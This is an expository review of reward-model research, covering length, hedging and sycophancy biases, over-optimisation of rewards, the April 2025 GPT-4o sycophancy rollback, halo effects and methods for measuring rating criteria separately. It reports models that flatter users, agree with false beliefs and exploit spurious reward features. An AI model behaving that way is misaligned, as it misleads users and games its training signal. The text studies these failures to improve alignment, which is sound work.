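The weight a reward model gives to length evidently depends on how developers choose the training pairs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs that change one quality at a time. The length test used school mathematics problems, with correct answers of about 170 words, incorrect answers of about 180 and longer correct answers of about 480. The oldest model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, did worse when the correct answer was long and sometimes preferred a short wrong one.

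All five models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that tracked each one and removing it. This lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by less than a point.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own, a user's wrong suggestion led it to prefer the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is collinear with useful signals in the network. We would expect this under premise 2 if users in the training data were usually right, but sycophantic labels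 could also produce it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) helps distinguish these explanations by comparing reward models with people on the same edited pairs. The models' preferences differed from people's by more than 50 percent for vagueness and jargon, substantially for length and sycophancy, and by only about 15 percent for structure, such as lists and headings. If the models had simply reproduced the raters' preferences, they should have matched people on these pairs. The gap is therefore evidence for premise 2, unless the people who labelled the training data had different preferences from those in the study.

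Criteria can also be linked in the responses that language models write. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Controlling for model and prompt, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. In pairs of such answers, a preference for brevity would be partly confounded with a preference for agreement.

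These studies support a weaker premise than the one in the argument. Two criteria are seldom perfectly collinear in real pairs, but some weights are so poorly determined that a change in the data can reverse their sign.

### Optimisation beyond the training data

Developers optimise a reward in two main ways. In *best-of-N* selection, they have the language model write N responses and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for diverging from the original model. With this penalty, ideal training would multiply each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

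*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how this goes wrong. A model gives three responses with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 percent quality and 40 percent something spurious. If the spurious part is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.82 when β is 10, because the best response becomes more likely relative to the middling one. When β is 50, training lowers average quality to 0.47, because the rare, bad response then appears 86 percent of the time.

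In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues measured this pattern, called *over-optimisation*, in language models. They treated one large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained other reward models on its labels. As optimisation continued, the true reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same problem in best-of-N selection and in methods that train on labels without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new labels slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

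Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of labels to the picture. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the original model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula resembles the expected maximum of n normal draws, which is about σ√(2 log n) above their mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels contain no information about the rest, so they cannot guide optimisation beyond that point.

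Extra labels raise the ceiling slowly because it depends on the number of comparisons through a logarithm. With p equal to 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it by 39 percent. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

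These experiments support premise 3, but their ground-truth reward is itself a scalar. They show that total reward stops improving or falls, but they don't show that any particular criterion gets worse.

### When a criterion suffers

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) follows one criterion, agreement with a user's false belief, from the labels to the trained model. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if responses that accept the belief have a higher average reward than responses that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this happens exactly when the log-odds of preferring the agreeing response are positive on average across pairs that contain one response of each kind.

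Agreeing responses can win most mixed pairs and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine mediocre corrections 60 percent of the time, but beats one excellent correction only 1 percent of the time. Its average log-odds of winning are then −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

The effect also depends on how many of the original responses agree with the false belief. If 30 percent agree, and each has a reward 1 higher than any correction, training with β = 1 raises their share to 54 percent. If only 1 percent agree, their share rises to less than 3 percent.

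Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

Correcting for one criterion can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimisation moving from length to confidence, though shorter answers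 might also have reduced accuracy directly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so training on the reward model alone did not cause the loss.

Tests on a fixed set of responses can miss such problems. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can score the same on such a set whether it succeeds, moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the testers know the true reward, because the outcome also depends on which language model the developer then trains. They also re-examined a published length correction on one benchmark. Across all prompts together, the correlation between reward and length had fallen from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter ones, three of them with a stronger correlation than before the correction.

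OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind, a GPT-4o update released to the public in April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had looked good in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Because several things changed at once, the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It fits biased labels better than collinear criteria, since users may really have preferred the flattery.

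### When one number is enough

A scalar reward can still work if all raters weigh the criteria in the same way. They then rank responses by the same total, and a single score for each response can represent that ranking completely. The criteria still matter to the raters, but choosing the best response does not require separate scores for them.

The pairs must also vary enough to identify the weights. In the example with one rater, the developer could add pairs that differ only in accuracy, by two points. The reward for accuracy alone predicts that the rater picks the more accurate response 88 percent of the time, the reward for warmth alone predicts 50 percent, and the equal mixture predicts 73 percent. A hundred labels on such pairs are enough to distinguish the three rewards.

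If the weights are correct, the reward stays correct outside the training range as long as the raters' values remain linear there. If extra warmth stops pleasing people after a certain point, a reward fitted below that point will still increase with warmth beyond it. The network can learn an unmeasured criterion that raters care about from the text, provided the pairs vary it independently of the other criteria.

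This reply is sound, but it depends on conditions that a developer has to check. High accuracy on held-out labels does not show that they hold, because the held-out pairs usually have the same correlations as the training pairs. The results of Fein and colleagues suggest that developers can come fairly close to meeting them for simple qualities such as length, but that agreement with the user remains confounded with correctness. Where raters' weights differ, more varied pairs will not make one score fit everyone, and a rater-specific reward model may do better.

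### What developers train on in 2026

Overall labels remain standard in published research. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues described learning a model of user preferences, explicitly or implicitly, as the typical approach. The newer public reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also learn one score from preference pairs, and one of them led a widely used leaderboard early in the year.

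Developers now use other signals alongside these labels. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combines rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published guidelines, and whether users like the answer. It added that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour, but did not publish the weights. Developers mostly keep such details private, so outsiders cannot tell what share of training in 2026 relies on overall labels, rubrics that score named criteria, or *generative judges*, which are language models that write out an assessment.

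The newer methods can still have the older problem. The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* uses a rubric but still learns its weights from overall labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that language models acting as judges also favoured responses with superficial flaws more often than people did.

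## Measuring the criteria separately

Developers can also ask about the criteria themselves, to learn a response's level on a criterion, such as how accurate it is, or the weight raters give that criterion. Neither determines the other. For example, developers can know that one response is more accurate and another is warmer without knowing which quality raters care about more. But once they know the levels, they can identify the weights from overall labels on sufficiently varied pairs, so measuring the levels makes existing labels more informative.

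### Ratings for each criterion

*HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024) describe datasets in which raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is the overall rating, and the table shows how closely the other four correlate with it.

| Criterion | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
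| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

These correlations depend on how much the levels vary as well as on the raters' weights, so the last two rows are not enough to show, as *HelpSteer2* infers, that its raters were less influenced by complexity and verbosity. Suppose raters give accuracy and coherence equal weight, and the two are independent and vary equally. Coherence then has a correlation of 0.71 with the total. If its spread halves, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the weights haven't changed. *HelpSteer2* explains its own drop for coherence this way, since stronger models wrote the newer responses and most of those responses were coherent.

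A correlation of 0.94 also makes correctness hard to separate from helpfulness. If the within-pair differences in the two scores were as closely correlated, estimating a separate weight for each criterion would take about nine times as many labels as uncorrelated criteria would.

Raters can also compare responses on one criterion at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they labeled helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single label. We would expect this if some raters judge each criterion the same way but weight the criteria differently. Still, raters disagreed on about a third of the separate judgments, so different weights can explain only part of their disagreement.

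Separate labels don't show how much extra helpfulness would make up for a loss of safety, because each criterion's scores are on their own scale, set by the noise in its labels. *Safe RLHF* leaves this trade-off to the developer, who can adjust the balance during training. The dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) could help estimate the weight of each criterion, because annotators gave some pairs both separate labels and a single one. The estimate would come from regressing the single label on the separate ones.

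### The halo effect

Raters who score criteria separately may not judge them independently. A rater who likes a response overall may score it higher on every criterion. Edward Thorndike described this *halo effect* in 1920, and Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson later defined it as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes", as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) recounts.

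A simple model shows the damage this can do. Let the rating on criterion k be

$$z_k = x_k + hU + e_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the level the rater would report without a halo, U is the overall impression, h is the strength of the halo and $e_k$ is random error. Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy. Accuracy and warmth are independent, and the levels and errors all have variance 1, as does the impression. If h is 1, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.52. A regression of the overall impression on both ratings then gives coefficients of 0.36 for accuracy and 0.09 for warmth. Warmth seems to count a quarter as much as accuracy, although the rater gives it no weight at all.

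Without the random errors, the regression would recover the correct ratio of the weights, because the weighted sum of the ratings would be exactly proportional to U. But if the impression depends on something nobody rated, the results are misleading even without random errors. If the rater cares only about length, which also has variance 1, and h is still 1, the regression gives accuracy and warmth a coefficient of one-third each, although the rater cares about neither.

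High correlations between ratings do not prove a halo, since a good language model may be both accurate and clear. A better test is to change something irrelevant and check whether the ratings change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) did this with a language model that coded business models. Adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business model shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points, compared with an endorsement from an unknown person. Using language models to score the criteria therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

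The evidence from people who rate AI responses is less direct. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 participants scored 29,347 responses from 21 models. At the end of a conversation, participants also rated only the response they had preferred on seven attributes, such as factuality, creativity and safety. When Chen and colleagues averaged these ratings for each model, the attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92 across models. Participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with refusal language as less creative. These perceptions may be partly accurate, because a longer response can contain more information. But participants rated the attributes after choosing the response, so their choice could have influenced the ratings.

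Style can also create a halo effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that confident or complex wording makes a text seem more truthful, and Chen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

### Asking raters for their weights

Before any conversation, PRISM participants also rated the importance of the same seven attributes from 0 to 100. The averages ranged from 54 for reflecting the participant's values to 90 for helpfulness. Bouyssou and Pirlot's objection applies to these ratings, because the question did not say how much the responses would vary on each attribute.

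Chen and colleagues tested whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more, and the result depended on how they measured the attribute. They first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factuality. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in stated importance raised the reward for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature by only 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. When they instead used other participants' perceptions of each model, the figure rose to 0.93 points. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, it was −0.06. The stated priorities therefore contain information about particular attributes, even though the ratings of those attributes are highly correlated.

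Length had a much larger effect, although the survey had not asked about it. With other features equal, a response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave it. This suggests asking raters directly about concrete features such as length.

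Each person's weights were hard to estimate from choices alone. The weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Participants had a median of six conversations, and simulations confirmed that with so few, even lasting differences of this size would produce correlations close to zero. Adding personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the whole population.

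The reasons people give for particular choices can also indicate how much each criterion matters to them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* has users compare options on single features as well as overall, and gives the example of someone who prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape. This may imply that they don't care about the mushroom's weight, but only if people mention everything that matters to them. In PRISM, the reasons people gave closely matched what they said they had perceived, but were only weakly related to measured features of the text.

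### Criteria found in existing labels

Developers can also search for criteria in labels they already have. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They give a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask for principles that could explain the choice, such as choosing the more polite response. They merge similar principles, have a model apply each one to every pair, and keep those whose choices best match the labels. A model then uses the resulting list, or *constitution*, to predict new labels.

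Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a dataset of human choices to test whether the method works even when the labels go against a model's own preferences. The model matched 34 percent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61 percent with one learned from 324 pairs. The method can also expose biases. A principle that favours the overly long response matched about 57 percent of the labels it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 58 percent in PRISM.

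A constitution lists criteria but not their weights. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles fixed and changed only how they combined them. A majority vote among the principles agreed 73 percent of the time with a language model that read the whole list. Rewriting the weaker principles raised agreement to 78 percent. It was also uncertain which response each principle favoured. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on the favoured response 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two runs of the same model.

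Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. This produced 4,469 different preferences, which they grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1 percent of the data. The most common were clarity (48 percent of choices), thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent).

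More than 89 percent of the preferences GPT-4o proposed fall into these 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as capturing that share of the variation in preferences across individuals, but the figure does not measure how well the categories predict anyone's choices. The categories are therefore not a basis in the sense of factors that reproduce raters' utilities. They also asked 50 people to guess why someone else had chosen a response, who picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time. This shows the reasons are plausible, but the people who made the original choices never confirmed them.

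Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the differences between responses suggest the features. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, then describes each difference using about four features out of 32. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates the feature's effect on choices:

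$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the difference in feature j, ℓ is the difference in length, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice at equal length.

Across seven datasets, predictions from these features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. The first two steps need no labels, so developers can check what a set of pairs can measure before paying raters. The pairs in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content and values.

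A feature can predict raters' choices without being a criterion they used. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the responses and concluded that raters disliked them because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The criterion was probably relevance, and a reward model trained on these labels might wrongly penalise sustainability where it matters. This is another example of the problem of omitted criteria. Options usually differ in many ways at once, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas observe in *From Weights to Words* (2026).

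Comparing the features with raters' own explanations provides a partial check. At least one of the four active features matched the written explanation 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. Language models that judge responses can also be right for the wrong reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such models' explanations with critiques written by people. When a model picked the right response, its critique was flawed 20 to 30 percent of the time. Training on human critiques improved both the labels and the explanations, but they are expensive to collect.

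A feature can be useful even when nobody knows whether it is one of the raters' criteria. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the safe answer in 46 percent of safety tests, up from 9 percent, with no clear loss elsewhere.

### Two absolute thresholds

Pairwise labels cannot show whether raters like both responses or neither, so we need a question about a single response. An *anchor question* asks whether a response is better than some fixed standard. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that if a response's utility is normally distributed, two such standards determine its average and spread.

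Let the thresholds be $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of raters who place the response above each one. Converting these shares into standard deviations gives $a_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The spread s and the average r are then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{a_1-a_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,a_1.$$

For example, let "acceptable" mean a utility of at least 0 and "excellent" a utility of at least 1. If 84 percent of raters call a response acceptable and 50 percent call it excellent, its average utility and spread are both 1. If only 69 percent call another response acceptable and 50 percent call it excellent, its average is also 1 but its spread is 2. Raters who compared the two responses would split evenly, so their comparisons would not show that the second is more divisive.

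Fang and colleagues assume that the utilities of different responses are uncorrelated. Combining the anchors with pairwise labels could also test this assumption. Suppose the anchors give two responses average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the utilities were uncorrelated, 76 percent of raters would prefer the first response. If 84 percent do, the correlation under Thurstone's law is 0.5. The calculation works only if the averages differ.

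Raters must also use the same thresholds, as they must when grading how strongly they prefer a response. Repeated labels from each rater could help, because a rater with low standards would be generous to most responses.

In simulations, the model recovered the average and the spread. It also outperformed the alternatives on four datasets where raters often disagree, including HelpSteer2, both as a reward model and when used to train a language model or select among its outputs. But the anchors in these tests came from another reward model or from scores that judges had given on several criteria, not from asking people anchor questions. If each response has only one such score, it falls definitely above or below each threshold, so the anchors contain no direct information about how much raters disagree. The results are therefore better evidence that anchors help with training than that they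 measure disagreement.

### How strong the preference is

Knowing which preferences are stronger can reveal how far apart responses are in utility. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C. If the first preference is stronger, B's utility is closer to C's than to A's. Comparing more of these gaps further narrows the possible utilities. With a rich enough set of responses, the order of the gaps determines every utility, except for the choice of zero and unit.

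Kaufmann and colleagues infer this order from signals such as response time. Their method sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest, but only within groups where the times are comparable, such as those of a single annotator. It then fits a Plackett–Luce model that ranks comparisons instead of options, scoring each comparison by the gap in utility between its two responses. Every ranking ends with an imaginary comparison whose gap is zero, which pushes the preferred response's utility above the other's.

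The method assumes only that faster answers indicate stronger preferences within each group. In simulations, it performed as well as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 percent as much data, and the advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the answer times. The assumption is less likely to hold for text, because a long response takes longer to read even when the choice is clear. Grouping comparisons by length as well would help.

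Their tests on language models instead used agreement between annotators as the signal. But low agreement can come from strong, conflicting preferences as well as from weak ones, as we saw with Thurstone's law.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider noise that varies between prompts. Binary labels identify only the reward gap divided by the prompt's noise. They add a *margin*, a minimum gap that depends on how strongly the rater preferred the response, and give each comparison the score

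$$\Gamma = \frac{\Delta - m}{q},$$

where Δ is the reward gap, m is the margin and q is the prompt's scale. They prove that known margins determine q and all the reward gaps if and only if nobody can reproduce the margins by giving each response a number and subtracting.

Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. Margins of 1, 1 and 2 fail the condition, because they are the differences between the numbers 2, 1 and 0. Margins of 1, 1 and 1 satisfy it. The reward gaps for the first two comparisons add up to the gap for the third, so they cancel:

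$$\Gamma_{AB}+\Gamma_{BC}-\Gamma_{AC} = -\frac{m_{AB}+m_{BC}-m_{AC}}{q} = -\frac{1}{q}.$$

If the scores are 1, 0.5 and 2, the left side is −0.5 and q must be 2.

The theorem takes these scores as given, but raters report only which response they prefer and a category such as "slightly better". The method turns the categories into equally spaced margins by convention. Most training prompts have only one pair of responses, which can never identify q, so Khorasani and colleagues estimate q with a network that pools information across prompts. They caution that the estimate may also reflect errors other than raters' uncertainty. Language models trained this way, with an adjustment for length, beat models trained on binary labels alone in 65 to 68 percent of comparisons on HelpSteer3. This gain shows that strength labels help in training, but the method could have produced it without recovering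 the noise.

### Pairs built around one criterion

Pairs that differ on only one criterion reveal a rater's weight on it, in units of the noise. Such pairs are hard to produce because changing one quality often affects others.

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this. The method starts from a criterion, such as citing primary sources, and generates prompts where it might matter. Several language models write 20 responses to each prompt. One language model judge scores how well each response meets the criterion, and another, which isn't shown the criterion, scores the response's overall quality.

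The method then applies two tests. The first keeps a prompt only if responses that meet the criterion have higher overall scores than those that don't, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. The second examines each pair. If $\Delta_A$ is the difference in the criterion score and $\Delta_B$ the difference in overall quality, the *attribution ratio* is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}.$$

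A pair with a criterion gap of 3 and a quality gap of 2 has a ratio of 1. If the quality gap is 6 instead, the ratio is 0.5, which is below the cutoff of 0.6, so the method rejects the pair. A large quality gap suggests that something besides the criterion makes one response better.

A high ratio does not prove that the criterion explains the quality gap. Suppose one response cites its sources and is also much clearer, with a criterion gap of 5 and a quality gap of 4. The ratio is 1 even if clarity accounts for the whole quality gap. Wang and colleagues use the ratio only to rank pairs, not as the share of the gap that the criterion causes. The same language model also served as both judges, so their scores may share biases, and a halo effect could raise the criterion score of any good response.

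The pairs also cannot show how much weight people give a criterion. The method keeps only pairs in which the response that meets the criterion also has the higher overall score, so the criterion always seems to matter. Estimating its weight would require human labels on pairs selected without regard to overall quality.

The pairs worked well as training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 of them scored 68.6 on a test of open-ended answers and 74.5 on creative writing, compared with 66.5 and 59.0 after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of focusing on one criterion.

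### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it can identify | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of each criterion | Levels as raters perceive them | Little or no halo | Several more judgments per response |
| Stated importance | Rough priorities among named criteria | Raters know what influences them | A short survey per rater |
| Features found in labels | What predicts choices | To read features as criteria, no correlated criterion is missing | Computing, but no new labels |
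| Two thresholds | Average and spread of overall utility | Normal utilities and shared standards | Many raters' answers about each response |
| Strength of preference | Relative sizes of utility gaps | The signal follows strength within each group | Little, if response times are already recorded |
| Pairs that differ on one criterion | The weight on that criterion, in units of noise | Nothing else that matters differs | Writing and checking every pair |

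Thresholds and signals of preference strength improve the measurement of overall utility but do not show how much each criterion contributes to it. Developers can combine them with repeats and abstentions, which separate lasting disagreement from noise, or with an option to report indecision. Best-of-three choices help recover correlations. To learn about the individual criteria, a developer still needs measured levels of them or controlled pairs.

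Controlled pairs can require many judgments even without human raters. Wang and colleagues use 120 judgments per prompt because each judge scores each response three times, and many prompts then fail the first test. Researchers could use fewer judgments by rating the criteria on a varied sample of existing responses, then collecting overall labels on the pairs where the criteria conflict most. They could check the estimated weights with a few controlled pairs.

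Ideally, different people would give the ratings and the overall labels, so that one person's impression cannot influence both. The two groups may still share a bias towards long or confident responses. The disadvantage is that the ratings describe what the first group perceived. If members of the second group disagree about which response is more accurate, the analysis will treat some of that disagreement as noise or as a difference in weights.
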